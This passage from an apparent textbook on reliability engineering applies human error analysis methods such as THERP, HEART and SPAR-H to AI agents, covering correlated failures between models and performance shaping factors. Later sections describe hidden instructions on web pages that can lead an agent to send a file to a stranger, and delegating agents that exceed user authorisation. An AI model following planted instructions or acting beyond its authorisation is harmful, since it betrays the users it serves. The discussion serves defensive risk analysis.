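When the first of two identical agents failed a job, the second also failed it 92% of the time. This rate lies between high and complete dependence. Swain and Guttmann placed no level there because it would hardly change the probability of a double failure. An intermediate level makes more difference when estimating the value of a second agent. Under high dependence, the second agent would have succeeded in 31% of the jobs that the first one failed, but it succeeded in only 8%.

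Some of this overlap could be because the first agent's bad work made the second one's job harder. The same study also had agents work on the same job separately, without seeing each other's output. Of the jobs that at least one of two copies of Mistral Small failed, both failed about 84% when they worked separately, compared with 90% when one passed its work to the other. Most of the overlap therefore does not depend on contact between the agents.

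Errors may also coincide because some jobs are hard. In METR's repeated runs, models mostly failed a given task every time or never. Two copies of such an agent fail on the same tasks, so they look completely dependent, but an analyst who knew which tasks were hard would find no remaining dependence. R. G. Easterling, a statistician at Sandia, made a similar point in an appendix to the 1980 handbook. If error probabilities vary between operators, days or plants, an analyst who multiplies averages will underestimate how often two errors occur together. An owner who cannot recognise the hard jobs in advance has to plan for errors to coincide, whatever the cause.

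The exact percentages probably do not apply to stronger agents, because these models were small, failed more than a third of the jobs, and could write only short answers. The researchers also set them to vary little between attempts, which would tend to make copies behave alike. In a smaller test with xAI's Grok 4.5 as the first agent and Mistral Small as the second, the first agent failed only 33 of 1,901 jobs, but the second failed in all 33. These failures are too few for a precise estimate, but they give no sign that the link between the agents' errors disappears when errors are rare.

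Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, conclude from this study that engineers cannot simply multiply the reliabilities of agents that share a model. The direction of the mistake depends on the system, as it did for Swain and Guttmann. If both agents have to succeed, multiplying was too pessimistic for the identical pair, predicting success in 38% of jobs when they achieved 60%. If one agent is meant to make up for the other's failures, multiplying is far too optimistic.

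In *MasDrift* (2026), Pan and colleagues also tested whether agents that delegate work to other agents stay within what the user has authorised, using 600 harmless tasks. In some hierarchies, violations became more common as the chain of delegation grew longer, even though the agents completed more of the work. Checking each high-impact action against the user's original request prevented violations with little reduction in the work completed. The agents' errors are dependent because the agents share a source of information, which suggests that a reviewer should read the original request instead of relying on another agent's account of it.

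### Whether different models restore independence

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that using a different model for the second agent weakened the link between the two agents' failures. They measured this link with an odds ratio, which compares the second agent's odds of failing when the first has failed with its odds of failing when the first has succeeded. Unlike the percentages above, the odds ratio does not automatically rise when one agent is generally weaker. Replacing the second copy with either of the other models cut the ratio to less than a sixth of its former size. The link also weakened in both arrangements without a handover.

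But the link between the two agents' failures was still very strong, and a weaker link does not guarantee a better second agent. The smaller Mistral model failed 97% of the jobs that the first agent failed, more than an identical copy did. The odds ratio fell because the smaller model also failed many jobs that the first agent got right. Switching to another company's model did not consistently weaken the link further, although the experiment tried only one model of each kind. Neither replacement matched the original's ability on every measure, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a weaker one.

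*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared far more models, using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Guessing would have produced 33% and 13%. Comparing two models' answers will therefore miss many of the questions that both get wrong, because the answers match. These percentages do not measure how often both models are wrong.

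Pairs of models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers, much as the handbook would predict for colleagues with similar training. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. Choosing two highly accurate models may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by comparing the models' answers.

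Kim and colleagues found a related problem when one model marked another's answers. The marking model accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and it underrated more accurate models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong.

Adding more models does not necessarily prevent them from failing together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) asked 15 models multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on more than 99% of questions. On 98.4% of the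 questions, at least one model was right, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

Varying only the prompt has less support. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work on computer code in which changing the prompts and randomness settings did not overcome the similarity among one model's outputs. Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over several attempts by the same model made only a marginal difference to the length of task it could complete. A different prompt may still help if the original wording caused the error, just as adding from the bottom up helped the taxpayer.

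Tools are more likely to fail independently because they can work in a different way. In the database example, a rule that blocks deletions on the live system does not depend on any model reading the names correctly. Pan and colleagues recommend controls of this kind, which the agent cannot switch off. But a tool can share an agent's error through its inputs. If the rule relies on the agent to report which database the agent is using, the rule will fail whenever that report is wrong. None of these experiments measured how often an agent and such a tool fail together.

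### Measuring the link

The rule for combining linked errors also applies to AI operators. The probability of two failures is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. An analyst can use the formulas for the five levels of dependence to see how much a result would change if dependence were weaker or stronger, but there is no reason to assume that the values of 5%, 15% and 50% are right for machines.

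The guidelines for choosing a level of dependence do not carry over well to models. "The same person" could mean the same run, a fresh run of the same model or a different model with similar training, and the experiments found that errors were linked differently in each case. The time between two tasks matters only if it changes what remains in the context. Two human checkers might be more independent if they work for different companies, but whether two models came from different companies was a poor guide to their independence. Until someone has measured the dependence between two copies of one model, it is sensible to assume that it is complete, in keeping with Swain and Guttmann's advice to choose the higher level when in doubt.

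Swain and Guttmann also preferred measurement, and repeated runs make it practical for agents. The company could run its first agent on restored copies of the database, collect the plans in which it chose the wrong database, and give them to the reviewer. The share that the reviewer approves is the probability that belongs in the event tree. If the first agent makes this error once in a hundred runs, about 10,000 runs will produce 100 faulty plans. Planting errors by hand would take fewer runs, but a reviewer may find those errors easier to spot than the mistakes its own model tends to make.

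The company should also include sound plans in the test, because a reviewer that rejects every plan would catch every error but be useless. As with any measured error rate, the company would have to repeat the test after changing either model or how they work together.

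## Performance shaping factors and error-producing conditions

A nominal HEP assumes ordinary conditions, so the analyst has to adjust it when actual conditions are better or worse. A *performance shaping factor* (PSF) is any condition of the task, the setting or the person that raises or lowers the error probability. Examples include glare on a display, a badly written procedure and a sleepless night.

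### External factors, internal factors and stress

Swain and Guttmann divided PSFs into three classes. *External* factors define the work. Some, such as noise, working hours and staffing, affect many jobs across a plant, while others, such as the amount of mental arithmetic required, are specific to a single task. *Internal* factors are what a person brings to the job, including training, recent practice, health and motivation. *Stressors* are forces that cause bodily or mental tension. Stress is strictly an internal factor, but they gave it a separate class because of its importance.

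External factors can be mundane. Some control rooms were so large that operators tried to read distant displays from where they stood, and misread them. Workers who had to wear radiation-protective clothing found it uncomfortable and hurried to finish their work. Kelly and Boring show their students a lathe whose controls would suit an operator 4.25 feet tall with an arm span of eight feet.

Many performance shaping factors depend on how well the work fits the person. In the United States people expect the letter C on a tap to mean cold, but in Mexico it stands for *caliente*, or hot. Swain and Guttmann warned that a design that violates such an expectation will make errors relatively likely. Even extensive training seldom removes the expectation completely, and people tend to revert to it under stress. A poor fit can also cause stress, for example when a task requires someone to take in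 more information than they can handle.

Swain and Guttmann used four levels of stress: very low, optimum, moderately high and extremely high. People need some stimulation to stay alert, so a long, uneventful watch can harm performance, just as an emergency can. The Reactor Safety Study had assumed that operators would be under extremely high stress during the most severe loss of reactor coolant, although no such accident had ever happened.

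In 1980 Swain and Guttmann thought it impossible to give each PSF a weight or to write an equation for their joint effect, because many of them interact in complex ways. They left the adjustment to the analyst's judgement. An analyst might halve an HEP of 0.001 to 0.0005 in particularly good conditions or double it to 0.002 in particularly bad ones, leaving the range of 0.0001 to 0.01 unchanged. The factor of two was only an example. Later methods supplied equations, but the numbers that go into them still depend heavily on judgement.

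### The HEART calculation

J. Williams proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1986. In HEART, a condition that makes errors more likely is called an *error-producing condition* (EPC). *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023) describes how the analyst chooses one of nine generic task types, each with a nominal human error probability, and then looks for relevant EPCs in a list of 38. Each EPC has a maximum multiplier, from 1.02 to 17. Unfamiliarity with the situation and a shortage of time are among those with the largest effects.

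The analyst also judges how far each condition applies, as a proportion between 0 and 1. The calculation is:

multiplier for a condition = (maximum − 1) × proportion + 1

HEP = nominal HEP × first multiplier × second multiplier × …

Suppose a task has a nominal HEP of 0.003 and the operator is short of time, a condition with a maximum multiplier of 11. If the analyst judges the shortage to be half present, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6, and the HEP is 0.003 × 6 = 0.018. A second condition with a maximum multiplier of 4, judged a quarter present, has a multiplier of 1.75 and raises the HEP to about 0.03.

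An analyst could read the proportion as the strength of the condition, while Baweja and colleagues describe it as the likelihood that the condition exists. Both readings give the same answer in this formula. If there is a 50% chance that the full multiplier of 11 applies and the condition is otherwise absent, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.

In the example, moving the proportion from 0 to 1 would raise the HEP from 0.003 to 0.033, and the analyst has to choose a value in between without guidance from the formula. A later version for nuclear plants, the Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment, revised the tasks and conditions with newer data but kept the same calculation.

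### The SPAR-H calculation

SPAR-H's starting error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis covers all thinking, from interpreting a complicated fault to simply deciding to act. The value of 0.001 for an action comes from error rates for simple movements such as pressing a button. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) tells analysts to include both diagnosis and action unless they can justify leaving one out, because operators rarely act without some thought.

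The analyst then rates eight factors.

| Factor | What the analyst judges | Levels worse than normal | Levels better than normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | Time available compared with time needed | Barely adequate, inadequate | Extra, expansive |
| Stress and stressors | Mental pressure, workload, heat, noise and similar burdens | High, extreme | None |
| Complexity | Difficulty and ambiguity of the task | Moderately complex, highly complex | Obvious diagnosis |
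| Experience and training | Practice and instruction relevant to the task | Low | High |
| Procedures | Existence and quality of written guidance | Poor, incomplete, not available | Diagnostic or symptom-oriented |
| Ergonomics | Displays, controls, labels and software | Poor, missing or misleading | Good |
| Fitness for duty | Fatigue, illness, drugs, distraction, boredom | Degraded, unfit | None |
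| Work processes | Planning, communication, supervision and management | Poor | Good |

Each level has a multiplier, and Boring and Blackman explain that most factors have one each for normal, degraded and severely degraded performance. The analyst multiplies the nominal HEP by the multipliers for all eight factors. If there is both a diagnosis and an action, the analyst calculates their HEPs separately, adds them and subtracts their product to avoid counting twice the cases in which both fail.

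Several bad conditions can push the result above 1, which is impossible for a probability. If a diagnosis has three poor conditions with multipliers of 10, 5 and 5, the combined multiplier is 250 and the HEP would be 0.01 × 250 = 2.5. SPAR-H then uses a correction, in which *N* is the nominal HEP and *M* the combined multiplier:

HEP = (*N* × *M*) / (*N* × (*M* − 1) + 1)

Here the formula gives 2.5 / 3.49, or about 0.72. It amounts to multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability. Multiplying the nominal odds of 1 to 99 by 250 gives 250 to 99, which is a probability of 250 / 349, also about 0.72. Odds can grow without limit while the probability stays below 1. When the HEP is small, the correction makes almost no difference.

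Whaley and colleagues apply the correction only if the ordinary product exceeds 1, which can make a worse situation appear safer. A combined multiplier of 99 gives a diagnosis an HEP of 0.99, but a multiplier of 101 gives 1.01, which the correction reduces to about 0.5. An analyst comparing several bad situations would do better to apply the correction to all of them.

Whaley and colleagues also suggest a lower limit of 0.00001 for the probability of error. They point out that men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour, so an analyst who predicts one error in a million would also have to account for the operator's sudden death.

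### Choosing which factors to count

Human reliability analysis methods differ in how many factors they use. *How Many Performance Shaping Factors are Necessary for Human Reliability Analysis?* gives a range from one, in methods that consider only time, to 50 or more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends 15 in its guide to good practice, although its SPAR-H method has eight. The developers Baweja and colleagues interviewed generally agreed that only a few factors have much effect on any given action.

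Under SPAR-H, analysts should leave a factor at its normal level unless it clearly drives performance. A missing procedure, for example, does not count if the operator would have done no better with one. Analysts also have to avoid counting one influence twice. A complicated action takes longer, which can make the available time look short, but the analyst should penalise both complexity and time only if each would cause trouble by itself.

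When analysts have too little information about a factor, SPAR-H gives it a multiplier of 1, the same as if it were normal. This may be reasonable for a licensed operator in a familiar control room. It is less safe for a new kind of operator, because conditions that nobody has examined will be treated as normal.

### Whether the effects multiply in people

Most methods multiply the effects of different conditions. Baweja and colleagues interviewed eight developers and researchers, who generally acknowledged that there was no strong mathematical reason to do so. The practice is largely traditional, and multiplying tends to produce higher, more cautious estimates than adding.

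How the multipliers are combined can matter more than any single multiplier. IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, adds the effects of 17 of its 20 factors. It subtracts 1 from each multiplier, sums the results and adds 1 back. The three poor conditions in the earlier example would then have a combined multiplier of 1 + 9 + 4 + 4 = 18 instead of 250. With a starting probability of 0.01, the HEP would be 0.18, compared with 0.72 after the SPAR-H correction. Adding can still produce an impossible probability. In a simulation by Baweja and colleagues, IDHEAS-ECA gave a result above 1 in about 1% to nearly 50% of situations, depending on the type of failure.

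The limited experimental evidence favours adding the effects of separate conditions. Baweja and colleagues reviewed studies of combinations such as heat and noise. The results were mixed, but two conditions together very rarely had a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. However, most of these studies tested only one or two factors, and some measured general performance instead of errors, such as one that found that ability and conscientiousness did not interact in predicting job performance.

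The scale of measurement also matters, because effects that add on one scale can multiply on another. In the Success Likelihood Index Methodology (SLIM), a panel of experts rates each factor and the weighted ratings are added up, which is why Baweja and colleagues count it as an additive method. But in SLIM the logarithm of the HEP is a linear function of that total, so each extra point on a factor multiplies the HEP by a fixed amount. An experiment that finds additive effects on a performance score therefore does not establish how error probabilities combine.

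Groth, in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, used factor analysis, which finds groups of variables that vary together, to identify combinations of factors that raise the probability of error by more than the net effect of the factors acting alone. If such combinations are common, a single rule that adds or multiplies the effects of all factors will be wrong for some of them.

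Conditions can depend on each other in two ways. Some tend to occur together, as poor training and poor supervision might at a badly run plant, so an analyst will meet the combination more often. One condition may also change another's effect on the error rate, as when a confusing display does more harm to someone who is tired. Conditions that often occur together can still have effects that simply add. CREAM, a method by Erik Hollnagel, deals mainly with the first kind of dependence. If at least four of five related conditions, such as training and available time, are making performance worse, the analyst adjusts the rating for working conditions in the same direction.

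For people, multiplying the effects of error-producing conditions is best treated as a cautious convention. It is unlikely to mislead an analyst much if only one condition is bad, but the result becomes less trustworthy with each additional bad condition.

### Shared labels and shared mechanisms

An AI operator's error rate also depends on its conditions, and most of the eight SPAR-H factors seem to apply to it. But the same effect can have different causes in a person and an AI. A night's rest would help a tired technician who makes more mistakes late in a long shift, but an agent that makes more mistakes late in a long run would resume after a night's pause with the same context and the same problem. If earlier errors in the context are the cause, as in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, correcting or removing them would work better than a pause.

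Calling an agent's higher error rate on late steps "fatigue" is harmless if the analyst only wants to record the pattern, but misleading if someone uses the label to choose a remedy or borrow a multiplier. The multipliers in HEART and SPAR-H describe how much a condition affects people. A condition that affects an agent in a similar way could have a much larger or smaller effect.

A practical way to compare the mechanisms of human and machine error is to check whether the same fix works for both. By this test, factors that describe the work apply to machines better than factors that describe the person doing it.

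### Procedures, interfaces, complexity and work processes

Procedures have the clearest counterpart in an agent's instructions, which can be incomplete or ambiguous just as a plant's procedures can. If the company in the database example told its agent to delete the old test records but did not name the database, a SPAR-H analyst would rate the procedure as incomplete. Naming the database would help both an administrator and an agent.

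The best level for procedures in SPAR-H includes *symptom-oriented* ones, which tell operators how to keep the plant safe even if they don't yet know what has gone wrong. An agent could have these too. For example, an instruction to stop if the table contains any order from the past week would protect the live database even if the agent believed it was connected to the copy, because the agent would only need to check the dates.

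SPAR-H rates a procedure by what it contains and how easy it is to use, but has no level for a good procedure that has been reworded. Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents are sensitive to rewording, so an owner who has measured an agent's error rate with one wording cannot assume that it holds for another.

The way instructions arrive may also affect how often an agent makes errors. SPAR-H treats frequent switching between procedures as a source of complexity. Users often give an agent its requirements over several messages, some of which amend earlier ones. The owner can test the effect by giving the requirements in one message in half of the runs and spreading them over ten messages in the other half. The final requirements, after any amendments, should be identical in both halves, so that a difference in errors can't come from a difference in the task.

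In ergonomic terms, an agent's tools, their names and the messages they return are its displays and controls. Whaley and colleagues report that operators become confused when one piece of equipment has several names, and that a single button for acknowledging all alarms makes it easier to clear an alarm nobody has read. Close parallels in software include two databases with almost the same name and a command that dismisses every warning at once. A backup tool that reports success after failing is equivalent to a faulty gauge. Most agents in the study by Rabanser and colleagues performed well when tools failed, but an obvious failure is easier to deal with than a false reading.

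An interface that works well for people may work badly for an agent. Coloured tape around a group of switches helps an operator who can see it, but not an agent that receives only a list of switch names. For that agent, the designer would have to put the grouping into the names.

Complexity is harder to transfer because SPAR-H defines it relative to the operator. A situation that is simple for an experienced crew may be very complex for a new one. Some differences in difficulty affect people and models alike. For example, adding one is easier for both than looking up a number and adding it. But the blocks of extra text that damaged the Qwen3 models' counter did not make the addition itself harder, and a clerk could have skipped the extra pages. An analyst could classify this extra text as complexity, but would need to remember that the category then includes material irrelevant to the task.

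Work processes in SPAR-H are a broad category covering planning, communication and supervision. A typical failure is a shift change at which the outgoing crew does not mention unfinished maintenance. Agents also have handovers, when one passes a summary to another or continues its own work in a fresh context from notes, and anything left out of the summary or notes is lost. Checking important actions against the user's original request, which prevented violations in *MasDrift*, helps in the same way that a written log helps an incoming crew.

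This factor also still applies to people after an agent takes over the operator's job. The company let the test and live databases share a password. Kelly and Boring summarise reports by 40 inspection teams at nuclear plants, of which 83% identified problems with management and organisation, 65% with procedures and 10% with workload. These percentages show how often inspectors noted a problem, not how much it raised the error rate. But they suggest that an analyst who looks only at the agent would miss much of what goes wrong.

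### Time and stress

SPAR-H compares the time available with the time required. Analysts can make the same comparison for an agent's budget, which may limit minutes, commands or the amount of text it produces while reasoning. An agent with 50 commands for a task that needs 60 will fail. Several of the developers whom Baweja and colleagues interviewed said that when people don't have enough time to finish a task, no other factor matters.

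The comparison between a person's available time and an agent's budget becomes less reliable once there is enough time. SPAR-H gives credit for extra time because people can use it to gather information, consult colleagues and notice mistakes. An agent may stop as soon as it has an answer, even if much of its budget remains. Reasoning before each answer may have protected some Qwen3 models from self-conditioning, but it also adds text to the context, and a mistake in that text can affect later steps. To find out whether a larger budget reduces errors, an owner has to run the same tasks with both the smaller and the larger budget. The test should measure the errors that matter most as well as the overall success rate, because a longer run gives an agent more opportunities to take an action that nobody asked for.

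People usually feel pressed for time because they are short of it. SPAR-H rates the shortage under "available time" and the feeling under "stress", and warns analysts against counting the same effect twice. With an agent, an experimenter can vary the two separately. The prompt can describe the work as urgent when the budget is generous, or the software can impose a strict limit that the prompt does not mention. Repeated runs with urgent wording only, a strict limit only, both, and neither would show which of them raises the error rate.

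If urgent wording led a language model to make more errors, "stress" would be a poor name for the effect. In SPAR-H, extreme stress involves a sudden or prolonged threat to someone's safety, self-esteem or professional standing, and the term also covers the physical effects of heat and noise. A language model has no body for heat to affect. An urgent prompt might make hurried, error-prone behaviour more likely because the model has learned from human writing, including accounts of people who rush and make mistakes. Since the effect would come from the text, deleting the urgent sentence would remove it at once, whereas a frightened operator is seldom so easy to reassure.

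Analysts also should not apply the human stress curve to agents without evidence. SPAR-H treats a little stress as normal because it helps people concentrate, and Swain and Guttmann placed the best performance between boredom and alarm. Analysts have no reason to assume that an agent performs better with a slightly urgent prompt than with a neutral one. Whether pressure leads an agent to break rules is a separate question from whether it makes ordinary errors more likely.

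### Experience and fitness for duty

In SPAR-H, analysts rate experience as low if an operator has less than about six months of relevant training or practice. Whaley and colleagues do not want them to treat this as a firm limit, because five months of thorough training may prepare someone better than several years in which the subject rarely came up. These durations don't apply to a language model, which is trained before the job begins and may keep no memory between runs, so repeating a task may give it no practice.

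The reasons for a low rating are more useful than the number of months. Whaley and colleagues say that training may count as low if the simulator does not behave like the real plant. Similarly, a model may have learned from an older version of the database software whose commands have since changed. The company can supply the missing knowledge by putting the current manual or a few worked examples in the context. Experience therefore overlaps with procedures for an agent, so the analyst should count the missing information only once.

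An operator's skill fades without practice, so SPAR-H accounts for the time since training. A model's stored knowledge stays the same between runs, but it becomes outdated when the software, the company's rules or the world changes. Repeating the old training would not update it.

Fitness for duty applies least well to an agent. This factor covers illness, alcohol, bad news from home and, above all, fatigue. Whaley and colleagues note that people tend to become drowsy after lunch, that night workers think less clearly in the early morning, and that performance typically drops after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring. Kelly and Boring note that humans, unlike equipment, have bad days.

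An agent that examines each log entry in a fresh context starts the last entry in the same state as the first, so it should not show the 30-minute decline. An agent that keeps all the entries in one context could get worse as they accumulate. The analyst should record the length of the context and the errors in it rather than time on the job, because the number of entries may double in a busy hour.

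An agent can still perform worse on some days than others, because its provider may replace the model with a new version or the service may slow down or stop. Outages set a lower limit on the probability that an agent fails to act, similar to the lower limit in SPAR-H. If the service is unavailable for one request in 10,000, there is little point in claiming that the agent will fail to act only once in a million. However, an outage does not explain why an agent would choose the wrong database, so an analyst should enter it in the risk assessment as an equipment failure and keep it out of the error probability.

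SPAR-H also lists overconfidence as a sign of degraded fitness. In a person, overconfidence may be a temporary state that a supervisor can notice, but in an agent it may be a property of the model that affects every copy. Measuring it once for the model is more useful than rating it before each job.

### Conditions with no human counterpart

Some conditions can affect an agent even though an analyst of human work would have no reason to record them. One example is the choice between two clear, equivalent wordings of a procedure. A human operator may prefer one, but an analyst would not normally give them different error probabilities.

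The order of fields in a data record may also be an error-producing condition. If a customer's refund appears before the original price instead of after it, most clerks will look at the labels, but a model may have learned to expect a particular order. The nearest human parallel is an English speaker who expects cold water from a Mexican tap marked C and gets hot. Most agents coped well when Rabanser and colleagues changed the data format, so field order belongs on a list of conditions to test and should not receive an automatic penalty.

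Hidden text on a web page can cause errors in an AI agent that it would not cause in a person. The page can contain white words on a white background, or words in its code that the browser never displays. A person sees nothing there, but an agent that reads the code receives those words in the same context as the user's request. If the words are an instruction to send a file to a stranger, the agent may follow it. An analyst using SPAR-H could describe the page as a misleading display. But a misleading gauge affects any operator who looks at it, while hidden text affects only an operator that reads the code.

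Hidden instructions also undermine a fixed multiplier, because someone who plants text can try different wordings until one works, while a confusing label does not change in response to the operator. Swain and Guttmann excluded people who mean to do harm from their handbook, and a similar limit makes sense here. An owner can measure how often an agent follows one set of planted instructions, but the result does not predict how often it will follow the next set. Restricting what the agent can do after reading an untrusted page is safer.

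### Measuring a condition's effect

With an AI operator, an analyst can replace a borrowed multiplier with a measured one. Suppose the company's agent connects to the wrong database in 20 of 1,000 runs with the two similar database names and in four of 1,000 runs with clearly different names. The error rates are 0.02 and 0.004, so the similar names have a multiplier of 5. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from about 1.7 to 15, so the company could be fairly sure that similar names raise the error rate, but not by how much.

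This also avoids a difficulty that the developers raised with Baweja and colleagues. The developers found it hard to give credit for good conditions because they had no clear baseline of ordinary human performance. An agent's owner can choose any configuration as the baseline, as long as every comparison uses it.

Four sets of runs can test whether the effects of two conditions multiply: one with neither condition, one with each alone and one with both. Suppose the error rate is 0.01 with neither condition, 0.05 with the first alone and 0.04 with the second alone, giving multipliers of 5 and 4. The rate with both conditions should then be 0.20 (0.01 × 5 × 4) if the effects multiply and 0.08 (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.03) if they add. In 5,000 runs with both conditions, the agent would make about 1,000 errors if the effects multiply and about 400 if they add, a difference large enough to see despite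 the uncertainty in the other three rates.

Many results are likely to be nearer to the sum if an agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task, as models mostly did in METR's data. A bad condition then raises the agent's average error rate by turning some reliable successes into reliable failures. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, one fails under good conditions, the first bad condition makes four others fail, and the second makes three others fail. If no task is in both groups, these account for eight failures when both conditions are present. Multiplying the fivefold and fourfold increases gives 20 failures, which would require another 12 tasks that the agent completes under either condition alone but fails under both together. Such tasks may exist, for instance if the agent can recover from an ambiguous instruction only when the database names are clear, but the analyst should look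 for them before multiplying.

Testing every combination of the eight SPAR-H factors at just two levels each would take 256 sets of runs. One of the developers suggested to Baweja and colleagues that researchers test factors in groups of three, which takes only eight sets per group. An agent's owner could start with the three conditions that seem most likely to occur together in the real job, and use the measured error rate for each combination directly, without either rule.

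## Skill, rule and knowledge as levels of performance

Two people can do the same task under the same conditions in different ways. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking, while a learner works through the steps one at a time, and the two are likely to make different mistakes. Jens Rasmussen built his *skill-rule-knowledge framework* on such differences.

### Watching technicians find faults

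According to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), Rasmussen's earlier work included designing a control room for a Danish nuclear reactor and studying how technicians traced faults in electronic circuits. He and a colleague, Jensen, published the study of technicians in 1974. They used *verbal protocols*, records of what people say about their work as they do it.

Rasmussen (1976), in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, summarised the results from 40 of these records. When measurements were unpleasant or risky to take, technicians reasoned carefully from what they already knew about the equipment. In ordinary workshop conditions, they usually took a rapid series of readings along the main signal paths and judged each one separately, which required only a rough idea of how the equipment worked. They kept to this routine even when thinking about the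 readings they already had would have found the fault sooner.

Rasmussen also recorded operators as they started up power stations. They said much less about how they reached their decisions, rarely mentioned planning or exact instrument readings, and seemed simply to know what was going on. They described their reasoning in detail only when something unfamiliar came up. Rasmussen concluded that long practice had given them a large store of routines that they could not put into words.

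### Three levels and three uses of information

Rasmussen set out the framework in full in 1983, in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*. At the *skill-based* level, a person decides to do something, such as ride a bicycle, and the movements follow as a smooth whole, without conscious control. People usually cannot explain how they do it or what information they are using.

At the *rule-based* level, a person in a familiar situation follows a stored rule that sets the order of several such routines. The rule may come from experience, a colleague or a written procedure. People can usually state the rule, but they may not think about its purpose while following it.

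A person who has no rule for the situation has to work at the *knowledge-based* level. This means setting an explicit goal, thinking of possible plans, and either trying them out or predicting their effects from a mental model of how the system works. "Knowledge" has a narrow meaning here. A doctor who recognises a common illness at once and prescribes the usual drug knows a great deal, but is working at the rule-based level.

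The levels operate together, since someone reasoning about a strange fault still turns the knobs by skill. Rasmussen thought the boundary between skill and rule was blurred and depended on a person's training and attention.

At the skill level, people use information as *signals*, which are continuous measurements that guide movement directly. At the rule level, they use it as *signs*, which mark a familiar state and trigger a stored action. At the knowledge level, they use it as *symbols*, which stand for properties of the system and can be used to reason about causes.

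Rasmussen's example is an operator with a valve and a flowmeter. While she adjusts the flow, she watches the pointer and turns the valve to keep it at the required mark. The distance between pointer and mark is a signal. Later, when she checks the meter as part of her routine, the reading is a sign. With the valve closed, a reading of zero is correct, but if the meter shows some flow, her rule is to recalibrate it.

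If she recalibrates the meter and it still shows flow through a closed valve, she has no rule left to apply. She has to consider that the reading may be true and work out how liquid could be getting through, perhaps because of a leak. She is now using the reading as a symbol, although the pointer is in the same position.

People find this last change difficult. Rasmussen quotes two operators who testified to Congress after the accident at Three Mile Island. One had taken a high gauge reading to mean too much coolant, because he interpreted it using an emergency procedure written for accidents the designers had foreseen. The other explained that the crew had been trying to decide which procedure to follow, though nobody had written one for what was happening.

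### Typical errors and the effect of practice

*Classification system for reporting events involving human malfunctions* (Rasmussen, Pedersen and colleagues, 1981) lists ways people go wrong, using a model that Rasmussen derived from 200 incident reports. Skilled movements can be badly timed or too forceful. A person may also continue a routine without noticing that the situation calls for attention, or start one task and drift into a more habitual one.

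Errors in applying rules often begin when a familiar cue suggests the wrong rule. *Rasmussen*, a set of teaching slides by Johnson, adds that people can also choose the right rule but remember it incorrectly. At the knowledge-based level, people typically err by overlooking a side effect or a hidden condition. People can attend to only a few parts of a problem at once, so they tend to follow one chain of causes and seldom go back to explore another.

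The operator with the flowmeter might therefore turn the valve too far, recalibrate a meter that was working, or stop a leak by closing another valve without realising that it also supplies a pump. Each error has a different remedy. A less sensitive valve would help with the first, a clearer sign of a faulty meter with the second, and a diagram of the pipes with the third. James Reason later used this framework as the basis for dividing errors into slips, lapses and mistakes.

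Practice moves work from the knowledge-based level towards the skill-based level. Rasmussen matched his levels to the three phases of learning described by the psychologist Paul Fitts, which run from conscious thought to automatic performance. An operator who has traced several leaks can follow a rule instead of reasoning about each one. She will find the next leak faster, but may also assume there is a leak when something else is causing the symptoms.

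The 1981 list fits the incidents well, but this is weak evidence for its predictions because Rasmussen had developed the underlying model from incident reports. He did not claim to be able to quantify all three levels. He wrote that skill- and rule-based performance were the easiest to measure, and that reliability engineers had made several premature attempts to quantify human performance. Most of the figures in the THERP handbook likewise concern actions that follow a rule.

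### Whether the finished work reveals the level

Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, doubted that anyone could apply the framework to a finished piece of work. If a spreadsheet calculates tax at the wrong rate, the person who built it may have mistyped the rate, followed last year's rule or misunderstood the law, and the cell looks the same in each case. Rasmussen and Jensen could distinguish the levels because they had recorded people at work. Panko added that the framework suits only experienced people, because novices have few rules and may not know enough to reason about the subject.

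Finished work is also a misleading guide to which errors people make. Panko describes a study by Allwood, who followed students as they solved mathematical problems and recorded 327 errors. About 60% were errors of execution, such as a wrong calculation, but the students caught 83% of these themselves. They caught only 48% of their errors in the method of solution, and none of the steps they had skipped. As a result, execution errors made up 29% of the errors left at the end. Skipped steps also made up 29%, although they were only 9% of the errors made.

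Rasmussen had an answer to part of this objection. He accepted that verbal reports might not reveal a person's actual mental processes, but thought the concepts people used could still identify the level. An operator who says she recalibrated a meter because it was reading high is following a rule, while one who says that water must be getting past the valve is reasoning about the plant. The 1981 scheme therefore left the psychological categories to specialists, who could interview the staff involved.

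This works only if someone asks soon enough, and it works least well for skilled actions, which people cannot describe. Panko's objection therefore still holds for an old accident report or a spreadsheet whose author has left. In these cases, an analyst can record what was wrong but should leave the performance level blank.

### Cummings's division of labour

In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Missy Cummings (2014) used Rasmussen's framework to decide which work to give to machines. She considered skill-based tasks the best candidates, as long as the sensors were reliable. An autopilot holds an aircraft steady better than a pilot can, because people struggle to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes and take about half a second to react.

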